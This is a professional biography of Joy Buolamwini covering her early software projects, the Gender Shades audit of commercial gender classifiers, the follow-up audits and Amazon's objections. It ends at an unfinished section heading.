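# Joy Buolamwini: A Professional Biography

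## Georgia Tech, Zambia and Oxford, 2008–2015

Joy Buolamwini is a Ghanaian-Canadian-American computer scientist, artist and advocate. Her tests showed that commercial software misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) to fight harms from AI. Legislators, journalists and the companies whose software she tested have followed her work since. Her first projects were health surveys, school tablets and phone apps, and some of the figures reported for them are larger in later accounts.

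Buolamwini was born in Edmonton, Alberta, where her father was finishing a doctorate, according to a 2025 interview on the podcast Design Matters. Her parents are Ghanaian. She spent her early childhood in Ghana, and the family moved to the United States when her father took a post at the University of Mississippi, according to the Fulbright Program's *Joy Buolamwini*. They later settled in Memphis, Tennessee. Her father is a professor of medicinal chemistry and her mother an artist, so she grew up feeding cancer cells in a laboratory and touring galleries at weekends. At nine she saw a television documentary about Kismet, a sociable robot built at MIT, and resolved to understand how it worked. Her Memphis high school had a teacher willing to teach three levels of computer science in one room at the same time, and she took all three. She also built websites for the school's sports teams instead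 of paying her dues.

### Georgia Tech and Peekaboo Simon

Buolamwini entered the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta in 2008 on a Stamps President's Scholarship, one of the institute's merit awards. The next year she was the youngest finalist in its InVenture Prize, a competition for student inventors, according to Georgia Tech's *Rhodes Scholar Shows ‘Compassion through Computation’*. She then received Google's Anita Borg Scholarship and, for two years, the Astronaut Scholarship. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2012, with highest honors according to *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), her statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

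That year she and three other Georgia Tech alumnae founded Techturized, a company that set out to give women personalized hair-care recommendations. Buolamwini had noticed the gap in the market when she stopped straightening her own hair. She was chief technology officer until she left for Zambia, when she planned to become an adviser. In 2025 she told Design Matters that the company had been about a decade early, and that a business called Myavana now offers the kind of analysis Techturized had planned, using a camera to examine strands of hair.

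Her best-remembered student project is a smaller one. In her third year she had to program Simon, a social robot at Georgia Tech, to interact with a person, and she chose peekaboo, in which players take turns covering and uncovering their faces. Simon could not detect her face. She checked her code and thought it was right. Short of time, she tried the program on her roommate, who had red hair and pale skin, and it worked. For the demonstration she made sure someone with light skin stood in front of the robot.

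Buolamwini dates this to about 2011. MIT Media Lab's 2017 profile, *The digital activist taking human prejudice out of our machines*, gives 2010. She started in 2008, so her third year would have included parts of both years, and the dates probably don't conflict. Every version of the story comes from her, though, including the one she published in 2018 as *When the Robot Doesn’t See Dark Skin*. The test also involved only two faces. Her roommate was a decent control, since the code and the robot stayed the same, but lighting and camera angle can also defeat this kind of software, and nobody measured them. The episode gave her a suspicion, but she didn't investigate it systematically until she met the same failure at MIT, where the software detected her only once she held a white mask to her face.

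Simon's face detection failed, though much writing about Buolamwini wrongly calls it facial recognition. She has used the term loosely herself. In the TED talk transcribed on Amara, she says "generic facial recognition software" when describing a program that was failing to detect her. *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a 2020 primer for non-specialists by Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, sorts the software by the question it is used to answer.

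Face detection determines whether an image contains a face and where it is. It can miss a face (a false negative, as happened with Simon) or draw a box around something that is not a face (a false positive). It does not identify or describe the person. Most later analysis depends on detection, so a person the detector misses may never be analyzed.

Gender classification software labels a detected face male or female, much as other programs estimate age or expression. Its developers choose the categories, and the software imitates the judgement a human observer would make from the picture. It has no information about how the person identifies. Buolamwini tested gender classification in her MIT master's thesis, *Gender Shades* (2017).

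Face recognition, in the strict sense, concerns identity and takes two forms. Verification compares two faces, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. Identification compares a face with a stored gallery and returns either a name or no match. Police use it to search databases of mugshots, where an error can implicate the wrong person. That is a different kind of harm from a robot failing to play peekaboo, and evidence about one task does not automatically apply to another.

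### The trachoma survey in Ethiopia

Around the same time, Buolamwini was telling anyone who asked that she wanted "to make an impact in African nations". She said so at a Georgia Tech meeting on technology and health, and an epidemiologist from the Carter Center, the Atlanta charity founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, turned out to need a programmer. The center was working against trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, in the Amhara region of Ethiopia. To find out whether treatment was working, it had to send teams from house to house to interview families and examine their eyes.

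King, Buolamwini and colleagues (2013) describe the paper system in *A Novel Electronic Data Collection System for Large-Scale Surveys*. Staff printed, stapled and distributed a four-page form for each household. Recorders filled it in by hand, copying the household's position from a GPS unit, and one wrong digit could place a house in a lake. Back at an office, 14 clerks spent 14 days typing in all the data twice. Comparing the two versions and resolving any differences by checking the original forms took another five days.

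Volunteer computer science students began work on a replacement by meeting with epidemiologists and survey managers to list what the software had to do. Buolamwini and her team then had ten weeks before the pilot, and she wrote most of her code in her childhood bedroom in Memphis. They built an application for Android tablets on top of Open Data Kit, a free tool for mobile surveys. They mainly added a way to organize records by household. A recorder entered the household once, and the program attached every resident's record to it, generated the identification numbers and could pick a resident at random for further tests.

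In 2011 she took it to Ethiopia. Eight experienced survey workers spent a day in the classroom and a day practicing, then visited 40 households over two days, half with tablets and half with paper. Recording took about as long with tablets (260 seconds per person) as with paper (264 seconds).

The pilot was more useful for the problems it exposed. Buolamwini had assumed internet speeds like those at home and designed the system to upload its data to a server, but the connection was far too slow. She rewrote the program at night under a mosquito net so that the tablets saved their data to removable memory cards, which supervisors could copy to a laptop. The mosquito net comes from her own account, which she was already giving in 2012, but King and colleagues confirm that poor connectivity during the pilot led them to an offline design. The team also replaced the first tablets, which had stiff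 screens and awkward batteries, with a different model. Recorders complained that it was hard to reopen a finished record when a missing family member came home, so the team added a list of absent people to the program.

The full survey took place later in 2011 in South Gondar, a zone of Amhara. King and colleagues compared it with a paper survey that used the same questionnaire in neighboring South Wollo seven months earlier.

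| | Paper, South Wollo | Tablets, South Gondar |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 9,263 | 12,064 |
| Residents listed | 38,851 | 50,858 |
| Residents examined | 33,800 | 38,652 |
| Residents refusing | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Errors in recording trachoma signs | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Household positions missing | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Household positions clearly wrong | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Total work, in person-days | 790 | 511 |
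| Cost of forms and data entry, or of equipment | $13,883 | $10,320 |

The tablets did not make the medical data more accurate, and slightly more people refused to take part. The tablets did save time, mostly after the fieldwork, because nobody had to type up the forms. Buolamwini said in 2025 that the system did in one day what had taken 30 to 90. That is fair for compiling the data, which took less than a day, though by the published figures the clerks had needed about 19 days. It is not true of the survey itself, which kept 13 teams in the field for 38 days. Some of the people who evaluated the system had also helped build it. King and colleagues acknowledge that the two surveys covered different places at different times, and that the cost figure excludes about four months of part-time work by the volunteer programmers.

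The program kept using the software, which is better evidence that it worked. *Prevalence of Trachoma at Sub-District Level in Ethiopia* identifies the software as Swift Insights in its account of the South Gondar survey. *Progress to Eliminate Trachoma as a Public Health Problem* covers 152 surveys in Amhara, and the teams collected data with Swift Insights in all but the first, which used paper in 2010. Buolamwini also became chief technology officer of a consultancy, Swift Tech Solutions. Her Aspen Ideas speaker biography, *Joy Buolamwini*, lists Ethiopia, Mali, Nigeria and Niger among the places where she led software development.

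Many accounts of this project cite a figure of 17 million, which is roughly the number of people living in the region that the trachoma program served. The survey teams examined 38,652 people, a number usually rounded to 40,000, and the two zones in the table had only 3.8 million inhabitants between them. Early accounts, including Buolamwini's own on the careers site TryEngineering, presented the 17 million as people whom the findings might help. In 2012 Georgia Tech wrote of a survey of 40,000 people that "could ultimately serve 17 million". By 2015 Buolamwini was saying that the system "has affected the lives of 17 million people", and in 2025 her interviewer on Design Matters introduced it as having reached 17 million. Better data may well have helped health officials decide where to keep handing out antibiotics, but that benefit is indirect and nobody has counted it.

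### Zambia

Buolamwini came home doubting her own role. "I cannot remain in a cultural cocoon centered on technology alone," she told Georgia Tech in 2012. She later described herself in Ethiopia as partly a Westerner parachuting in, with software full of guesses about a place she did not know. People who lived there would not have made the mistake about the internet. So for her Fulbright fellowship, a US government grant for study and work abroad, she decided to teach young people in Zambia to program and let them choose what to build.

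The fellowship was for 2012–13, and she planned to leave for Lusaka early in 2013. Her nominal host was the Zambian Institute for Sustainable Development, a nonprofit that pays for schooling. In Zambia she set up Zamrize, an initiative that taught young Zambians to write mobile apps. Fulbright rules barred her from taking direct payment, so she bartered with Mark Bennett, the founder of the e-learning company iSchool Zambia. He provided a house and office space, and she trained students whose apps his company could use. A crowdfunding campaign with a target of about $10,000 paid for laptops.

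The barter began when Buolamwini asked Bennett who had written the software for the ZEduPad, iSchool's tablet for schools. He told her that the company used developers in Eastern Europe because it could not find the skills locally. She asked whether he would put apps on the tablet if she trained Zambians to make them, and he agreed. In a 2015 interview, the Rhodes Project's *Joy Buolamwini Profile*, she said that thousands of ZEduPads had gone out with health apps by Zamrize participants already installed. That figure, like nearly everything known about the bargain, comes from her. The State Department's *Fulbright Alumna Promotes STEM Education for Girls at Clinton Global Initiative* (2014) confirms that she founded Zamrize and what it was for, but gives no count of students or apps.

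The women's rights app is better documented. Buolamwini worked on it with Asikana Network, a Zambian group for women in technology that was already running courses in web and mobile development, according to *The Asikana Network*, a profile in issue 18 of the journal *Feminist Africa*. The app, called WRAPP, explained women's legal rights and gave health information. In July 2014 Facebook chose it as one of 13 services in its Internet.org app, which customers of the Zambian carrier Airtel could use without paying for data. Fairchild (2014), in *For Facebook, access to women's rights information is a basic one*, calls the app "Asikana-built" and interviews the network's co-founder, Chisenga Muyoya, but does not mention Buolamwini. That fits Buolamwini's own account, in which her role was to "facilitate" the app's creation, and is a reason not to credit her as its sole author.

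She has also said that the app was available to over 3 million Zambians. By Fairchild's figure, only about 15% of the country was online in 2014, or a little over 2 million of some 15 million people. The 3 million is therefore more likely to be the number who could have opened the app than the number who did.

### Oxford and the Service Year

Buolamwini won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for graduate study at Oxford, before she left for Zambia. Georgia Tech announced the award on 17 November 2012. She was one of 32 Americans chosen that year and the institute's fourth winner. The announcement said she planned to take degrees in African studies and in global governance and diplomacy, but after arriving in 2013 she studied for an MSc in Education (Learning and Technology) instead. The subject suited her, since she had just spent months teaching people to code. She completed the degree with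 distinction in 2014.

The scholarship had at least another year left. She won a place on a global health course because of her Ethiopian work, but then decided she did not want it. She had never felt at home in that field, where the songs she made up about pit latrines had been poorly received. She wanted to continue with Zamrize, so she wrote the Rhodes Trust a 40-page proposal for a year of service in place of a second degree, including details such as the type of visa she would need. The Trust agreed, though by her account it first told her not to get her hopes up because it did not change much.

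The Rhodes Project called this the first formal Service Year, though older scholars told Buolamwini that they had taken such years unofficially long before her. She says that others have used the official version since, but fewer than the Trust expected. She thinks this is because people who win Rhodes Scholarships are good at academic competition and mostly don't take risks, so they prefer a near-certain Oxford master's degree to a year without a qualification.

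Her own project for the year was Code4Rights, which she had launched in September 2014 at the Clinton Global Initiative, a conference in New York. It combined the teaching method of Zamrize with the subject of WRAPP. Women would learn to program by building an app about rights in their own community, together with a local organization that knew the subject. The Oxford app, First Response, dealt with sexual violence among students. It takes survivors and their friends through their options, such as going to a referral center, calling the police or getting medical care, and lists local contacts.

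Several groups made the app. The University of Oxford lists it as a student project led by Eden Tanner, a co-chair of the student campaign It Happens Here. The campaign wrote the content with the Oxford Sexual Abuse and Rape Crisis Centre, as the student newspaper Cherwell reported, and a university innovation fund helped pay for the app. Code4Rights taught the programmers. They were women students, most with little or no coding experience, who built the app over ten months, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford students launch new app supporting sexual assault survivors*. Over 30 people contributed, according to the project page, MIT Media Lab's *Code4Rights*.

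Outside sources document this project better than anything else Buolamwini did with students in these years. Beginners learned enough to finish a working app, and the university and Cherwell (2015) both covered its release for iPhone and Android that October. Both reports came too early to show how many survivors used it or whether it helped them. By then Buolamwini had a place at the MIT Media Lab. She had applied nowhere else, and had applied there only after her father reminded her that neither a Fulbright nor a Rhodes was a doctorate.

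## The MIT Media Lab, Gender Shades and the founding of the Algorithmic Justice League, 2015–2018

Buolamwini arrived at the MIT Media Lab in 2015 to study for a master's degree in media arts and sciences. She joined the Center for Civic Media, whose director, Ethan Zuckerman, supervised her thesis.

### The Aspire Mirror

In her first year, Buolamwini took a course called Science Fabrication, in which students read science fiction and built something inspired by it. In one workshop, they drew cards describing an object from the future. Her cards called for an optimistic artwork from about five years ahead, and she sketched a hall of paintings that visitors could walk into to become another being. She told the story in a 2019 exhibition essay that Google Arts & Culture republished. She couldn't make the paintings, so she put half-silvered glass over a computer screen. Viewers saw their reflection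 with the screen's image over it, so they could see a lion's face in place of their own.

She called it the Aspire Mirror. To keep the lion aligned with the viewer's face as the viewer moved, she added a webcam and face-tracking software, but the software kept losing her face. One night she came back from a party with a white Halloween mask and put it on as a last resort. The software detected the mask and the lion appeared in the mirror, but when she took the mask off, the software stopped detecting her. It detected her lighter-skinned colleagues almost at once, and she chose a volunteer with lighter skin for the demonstration, as she had with Simon at Georgia Tech.

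She says the mask matched what the software had learned to treat as a face better than her own face did. Developers train a detector on many pictures of faces, and it works badly on faces unlike those in the pictures. This explanation is plausible, but she didn't test it at the time. As with Simon, the camera may have contributed. In the talk transcribed on Amara, she mentions "a cheap webcam", which could have underexposed dark skin before the software processed the picture.

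The problem came back when she reused the code in Upbeat Walls, a team project that let people paint a wall with colored light by moving their heads. Darker-skinned users had trouble with it, and the team again relied on a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate the project.

Accounts differ on which of these episodes led to her research. In *Fighting the “coded gaze”*, a talk that the Ford Foundation published, Buolamwini says she decided to investigate when the mask worked. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* (2018) traces the work to Upbeat Walls. In the 2019 essay, she says neither failure seemed urgent until she read *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 Georgetown Law report. It found that police could search face recognition networks covering more than 117 million American adults, and that nobody had audited those systems for accuracy.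 The essay's version is the most convincing because it explains why more than a year passed between the mask and the first systematic test.

### The coded gaze and the Algorithmic Justice League

Buolamwini first used the term "the coded gaze" in a Medium article in May 2016. In her 2017 master's thesis, she defined it as bias in AI that can lead to exclusion or discrimination, and argued that any technology people create will reflect their values, priorities and, if nobody checks, their prejudices. By 2019 she was defining it as a reflection of the preferences and prejudices of "those who have the power to shape technology". She extended it in her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), to the ways in which discrimination "and other harms" enter algorithmic systems.

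In the Medium article, Buolamwini called for an "Inclusive Code" movement, which became the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL). In her thesis, she credits the final nudge to hearing the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, speak at the Harvard Book Store. Buolamwini founded AJL in 2016, the year she gives in an article for TIME. MIT News' *Joy Buolamwini wins national contest for her work fighting bias*, from January 2017, says she launched it "late last year". The idea dates from the spring of 2016 and the public launch from that autumn, so biographies that tie the founding to the mask in 2015 date it too early.

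Buolamwini started AJL as a graduate student, alongside her thesis. At its launch she wanted it to draw attention to bias through media and exhibitions, give people somewhere to report their own experiences, and develop ways to hold software makers accountable. By August 2017 it was also working with the Bocoup Foundation on a website where volunteers could label the people in face datasets, so that researchers could see who was missing.

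Buolamwini's first projects were for the public. Her thesis lists *The Coded Gaze: Unmasking Bias*, a short documentary that premiered at the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston. MIT News calls the video she premiered there in November 2016 the "InCoding Manifesto", which may be an earlier title for the same film. Her TEDxBeaconStreet talk, in which she put on the white mask, had more than 750,000 views by August 2017.

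In early December 2016 Buolamwini went to a preview of *Hidden Figures*, the film about three Black women mathematicians at NASA, and met Margot Lee Shetterly, who wrote the book it was based on. She then entered The Search for Hidden Figures, a contest for women and girls in science and technology that PepsiCo and the film's studio, 21st Century Fox, ran with the New York Academy of Sciences. On 12 January PepsiCo (2017) named her one of two grand prize winners, chosen from more than 7,300 entries. She won a $50,000 scholarship, which she planned to spend on tools for finding bias in machine learning.

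### Building a fairer test

After the TED talk, Buolamwini thought someone might check her claims, so she ran her speaker photograph through several companies' facial analysis software. Most of the programs found no face, and those that did labeled her male. Because this was only one woman's photograph, finding out whether the problem was general required testing the software on many faces whose correct labels were known.

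Researchers already had such collections, called benchmarks, but they contained few darker-skinned women like her. Buolamwini examined two of them, IJB-A and Adience. IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2015, was meant to be geographically diverse. Adience was for age and gender classification. She looked at one photograph of each person and sorted it by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale that dermatologists use to judge how skin responds to sunlight. People with lighter skin, types I to III, made up 79.6% of the 500 people in IJB-A and 86.2% of the 2,194 she could label in Adience. Only 22 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

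Face detection software may have caused part of the skew. Researchers often gather benchmark photographs by running a face detector over pictures from the internet. If the detector misses darker faces, they are left out of the benchmark, so researchers can't discover the failure by testing the detector on it.

Her alternative was the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB). Members of parliament are public figures, and governments post their portraits online under fairly permissive terms. She chose countries with high proportions of women in parliament: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker-skinned faces, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter-skinned faces. Six small programs collected one portrait of each of 1,270 members from the parliaments' websites.

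Buolamwini used skin type instead of race because racial categories vary between countries and people within one category can look very different. For the thesis, one research assistant without dermatological training labeled the portraits. For the paper that followed, Buolamwini and her co-author, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had three people label them and a surgical dermatologist, Helen Raynham, decide the final skin types. The number of darker faces fell from 596 to 589, so the first labels had been close overall. Buolamwini and Gebru also combined the six types into two groups, lighter and darker, because anyone judging skin from a photograph can easily be off by one type.

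They then divided each group by gender. Buolamwini took this approach from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose idea of intersectionality holds that Black women can face discrimination that does not show up when courts consider race and sex separately. Similarly, software may have reasonably low error rates for women overall and for darker faces overall but a high error rate for darker women.

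### What Gender Shades found

In April and May 2017 Buolamwini tested gender classification software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. Google had no public gender classifier at the time. Amazon was not among the companies tested, though biographies sometimes list it because a later audit covered it. The results first appeared in her thesis, which she submitted in August 2017. The better-known version is the paper with Gebru, *Gender Shades*, presented in February 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. It gives these error rates:

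| Software, spring 2017 | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three systems performed worst on darker-skinned women. The highest error rate for that group was IBM's 34.7%, compared with a high of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, from Face++. Darker skin did not always mean more errors, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, and much better on them than on lighter-skinned women. The companies have since replaced or improved the software tested.

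In the paper, Buolamwini and Gebru mistakenly describe the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would normally measure how often the software was wrong when it output "female" or "male". The numbers are the share of each group that the software misclassified, as the thesis presents them. This mistake in terminology doesn't change the findings.

Microsoft's software was right on 93.7% of PPB, but that overall figure doesn't show how errors differ between groups. Each group's contribution to the remaining 6.3% is its error rate multiplied by its share of the benchmark. The last two columns repeat the calculation using the mix of people in IJB-A.

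| Group | Microsoft's error rate | Share of PPB | Points of overall error | Share of IJB-A | Points with IJB-A's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 21.3% | 4.4 | 4.4% | 0.9 |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 25.0% | 1.5 | 16.0% | 1.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 23.3% | 0.4 | 20.2% | 0.3 |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 30.3% | 0.0 | 59.4% | 0.0 |
| Total | | | 6.3 | | 2.2 |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for about 70% of the errors. With the same error rate for each group, the software would have scored about 97.8% on IJB-A's mix of people. This figure is only a calculation, and a real test would have given a different result because IJB-A's photographs are harder to classify. A company testing on a benchmark like that would have had little reason to suspect that its product misclassified one darker-skinned woman in five.

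Microsoft ranked best in the paper, and Gebru worked at Microsoft Research by the time it appeared. But she worked on it as a graduate student at Stanford, and Buolamwini's thesis ranks the companies in the same order.

Some biographies give higher error rates. The figure of about 47% is accurate only for women with the darkest skin, type VI, and only for two of the three systems, for which MIT News gives 46.5% and 46.8%. Random guessing would have been wrong about 50% of the time. By the thesis's labels, PPB contained 118 women with type VI skin, so this figure is less certain than the one for all darker women. Buolamwini's 2019 essay gives 37% as the companies' highest error rate for darker women, but the correct maximum is 34.7%. The 37% matches the thesis's result for a fourth program, a free academic classifier also called Adience, which she left out of the paper.

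The thesis also contains some dramatic ratios, such as darker women being 136 times more likely than lighter men to be misclassified. The academic classifier misclassified 36.79% of the darker women and 0.27% of the lighter men, which was one man. The ratio would have been infinite if the software had classified him correctly, so the gap in percentage points is a much better summary.

### Photographs, labels and other limits

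About 97% of the darker faces in PPB came from the African parliaments, so any other difference between the African and European portraits could look like an effect of skin type. The European pictures tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the parliament had both lighter and darker members. There, the error rates for darker women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft made no errors on the other South African portraits. The sample included only about 27 lighter women, but picture quality alone can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

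The photographs probably made the test too easy, because parliamentary portraits are posed and well lit. Buolamwini and Gebru expected more errors on ordinary pictures. The error rates in Buolamwini's thesis also left out faces that the software failed to detect, the problem that had prompted the project.

The results were also limited in scope. The software offered only two labels, male and female, and the companies did not explain whether these meant sex or gender identity. The researchers chose the correct label for each person based on name, title and appearance, so the study doesn't show how the software treats transgender or nonbinary people. PPB also left out Asia and the Americas, though the researchers had chosen Face++ partly to see whether software from China did better on Chinese faces, as earlier research on face recognition had suggested. The Fitzpatrick scale was rough too,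 since three of its six categories cover skin that people would usually call white.

Gender Shades is most often misread as a test of face recognition. PPB has only one picture of each person, so it could not be used alone to test face recognition. Buolamwini told MIT News that the same data-driven techniques are used to identify suspects and unlock phones, which was a good reason to test those systems too. Gender Shades called for separate studies of detection, verification and identification.

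### Is skin type the cause?

Gender Shades showed who the software failed on, but not why. The usual explanation is that the companies trained it on too few darker-skinned women, but Buolamwini couldn't check this because none of the three had published what was in its training data. Results from an academic classifier in her thesis suggest that the number of people from each group in the training data is not the whole explanation. The classifier was trained on the Adience dataset, which has slightly more lighter-skinned women than lighter-skinned men, yet it got 31% of the lighter-skinned women in PPB wrong and almost none of the lighter-skinned men.

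In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research (2018) tested skin color directly. They assembled a close copy of PPB, with 1,204 portraits, and ran it through the August 2018 version of their employer's classifier. It correctly classified about 82.5% of darker women and about 99% of everyone else, so the gap had narrowed but not closed.

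Next they changed only the color of people's skin in the pictures. Light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, so they adjusted that, using either a simple shift or a slower method that looked more realistic. If skin color were the cause, lightening a misclassified woman's face should have corrected the result, but it usually didn't. Of 212 darker women, the simple method corrected the results for five and the realistic one for nine. Darkening the faces of 296 lighter women caused no new errors with the simple method and two with the realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

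"Minimal" is a little strong for the darker women. The software had misclassified only about 35 of the 212, so the realistic method fixed roughly a quarter of the errors by correcting nine. Most of the errors are still unexplained.

Hair looked like a better explanation. The classifier correctly identified 92% of darker women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair, and 72% of the darker women in the portraits had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter women. To test this, the researchers cropped the hair out of the pictures, and darker women still had the most errors. However, they had to use other classifiers because IBM's commercial service could not work with such tightly cropped faces. The experiment therefore shows that a gap can exist without hair, but not that hair played no part in IBM's errors.

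Finally, they trained their own simpler classifier on photographs of celebrities and looked for the smallest part of each face needed to produce a label. For women, this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible makeup. They suggested that the software had learned what famous and mostly European women look like in photographs, and that it failed on women whose features or makeup were different. This is the least certain of their findings because it comes from their own model rather than one IBM sold.

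None of this contradicts the error rates in Gender Shades. Buolamwini and Gebru had written that darker skin "alone may not be fully responsible" for the errors, and that it might go along with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. In her thesis, Buolamwini had called for research on features other than skin type. Muthukumar and colleagues quoted that call as a reason for their study and thanked her for her comments on the study. They had set out to build a classifier that ignored skin color, hoping that companies could then use less diverse training data, but they ended up recommending more diverse data, with people of different professions, cultures and incomes as well as ethnicities.

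## Follow-up audits, public advocacy and the doctorate, 2018–2022

In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the Gender Shades test on the same parliamentary portraits to find out whether publicly naming companies had made them fix their software. Raji, an engineering student from the University of Toronto, was an intern at the MIT Media Lab that summer, according to U of T Engineering.

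### Retesting the companies

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested Microsoft, Face++ and IBM and added two companies that Gender Shades had not covered. They chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small American firm, because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. They found these error rates:

| Software | Darker women, spring 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
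|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Every classifier still did worst on darker-skinned women, but the three original companies had cut their errors on that group by between 18 and 30 percentage points. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. Buolamwini had sent all three the paper in December 2017 with the companies' names removed, much as security researchers often tell a company about a flaw before they publish it. The press reported the results and named the companies in February 2018.

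The audit likely prompted the fixes. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and Amazon, which the audit had not named, had an error rate close to the worst of 2017. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. IBM's fix was also far from complete, since its new version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

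Microsoft and Amazon also seem to have fixed little beyond what the auditors had measured. In October 2019 Raji, Buolamwini and four others tested several kinds of facial analysis on pictures of 80 celebrities. They reported in *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru et al., 2020) that Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classifiers now had gaps of half a percentage point or less between groups. Clarifai, whose gender classifier had never been publicly audited, had a gap of 19 points. In estimating age, however, Microsoft's and Amazon's systems both did about 29 points worse on darker-skinned women than on the group they handled best. The sample was small, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss.

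Raji and colleagues warned legislators against treating a good audit result as proof that a system is safe. They also questioned whether gender classification was worth improving, because even an accurate classifier has no correct label for a nonbinary person.

### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, Amazon's general manager for AI, called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a post on the Amazon Web Services blog. Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, offers both gender classification and face recognition.

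Wood mainly objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis but drawn conclusions about facial recognition. He pointed out that their stated aim was to expose weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a Washington technology think tank, agreed with him and criticized nearly all the press coverage for the same mistake. Wood and ITIF were right about the terminology, because an error rate for guessing gender doesn't measure how often a system errs in identifying suspects.

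His other objections were weaker. He said the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition, which Amazon had improved in November. The update was a reason to repeat the test, but it didn't make the August result wrong. He also reported that Amazon had tried gender classification on 12,000 pictures of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference between the groups. He gave no error rates, so readers could not check how the software did on Black women.

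Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon advised police to ignore any face match that scored below 99%. Wood said the researchers had not disclosed their threshold. They had used none and had accepted whichever gender label scored higher. A threshold can change the error rate a great deal. When IBM tested its own updated classifier, it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. A company can legitimately set such a threshold, but the lower figure means little unless readers know how many faces it left out.

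Police did not necessarily follow the advice. An Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition said "we do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

Buolamwini told Congress that Wood and another Amazon executive had made "verifiably false claims", including that she had not made her methodology available. Her thesis had described it in 2017, and researchers could get the portraits for noncommercial use. Wood's post makes a narrower complaint, about missing confidence levels. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported that about 45 other researchers had defended her in an open letter, which called on Amazon to stop selling the service to police. By June the letter had more than 70 signatures, including that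 of Yoshua Bengio, who had recently won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

### Do the two kinds of error go together?

Nobody in this dispute had checked whether faces that a gender classifier mislabels also cause errors in face recognition. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) did so in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, using about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs of Black and white Americans. They ran the photographs through three gender classifiers, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, and then used two face recognition programs to compare pairs of photographs.

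A face recognition program scores how similar two photographs are. It makes a false match if it gives photographs of two different people a high score, and a false non-match if it gives two photographs of the same person a low one. If gender-labeling errors were linked to recognition errors, photographs with the wrong gender label should have caused more false matches and more false non-matches.

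Wrong gender labels did cause more false non-matches. Two photographs of the same person tended to get a lower similarity score when one label was right and the other wrong. But false matches between different people became less likely when one of the two photographs had a wrong label, perhaps because the program was then comparing a male-looking face with a female-looking one. Pairs in which both labels were wrong had higher scores, but there were very few of them.

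Wood was right that the gender results could not stand in for a test of face recognition. They could even mislead about false matches, the most dangerous kind of error, because a false match in a police search points to an innocent person. In 2019, however, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The rates were often highest for African American women, the same group for whom gender classifiers did worst. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so NIST's results could not show how well it recognized faces.

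Qiu and colleagues also report later results for Amazon's gender classifier. Its error rate for darker-skinned women in Buolamwini's portraits had fallen to 3.3%, although they warn that companies may have trained their software on those portraits by then. On the mugshots, it misclassified 7.1% of the Black women and 0.5% of the white men.

Face recognition has become far more accurate since 2019, but differences between demographic groups remain. NIST's running results, which it was still updating in 2025, show that false match rates for many algorithms vary widely by sex, age and region of birth, and are often highest for older women from Africa or Asia. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that police used to search their national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a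 false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women).

### From accuracy to use

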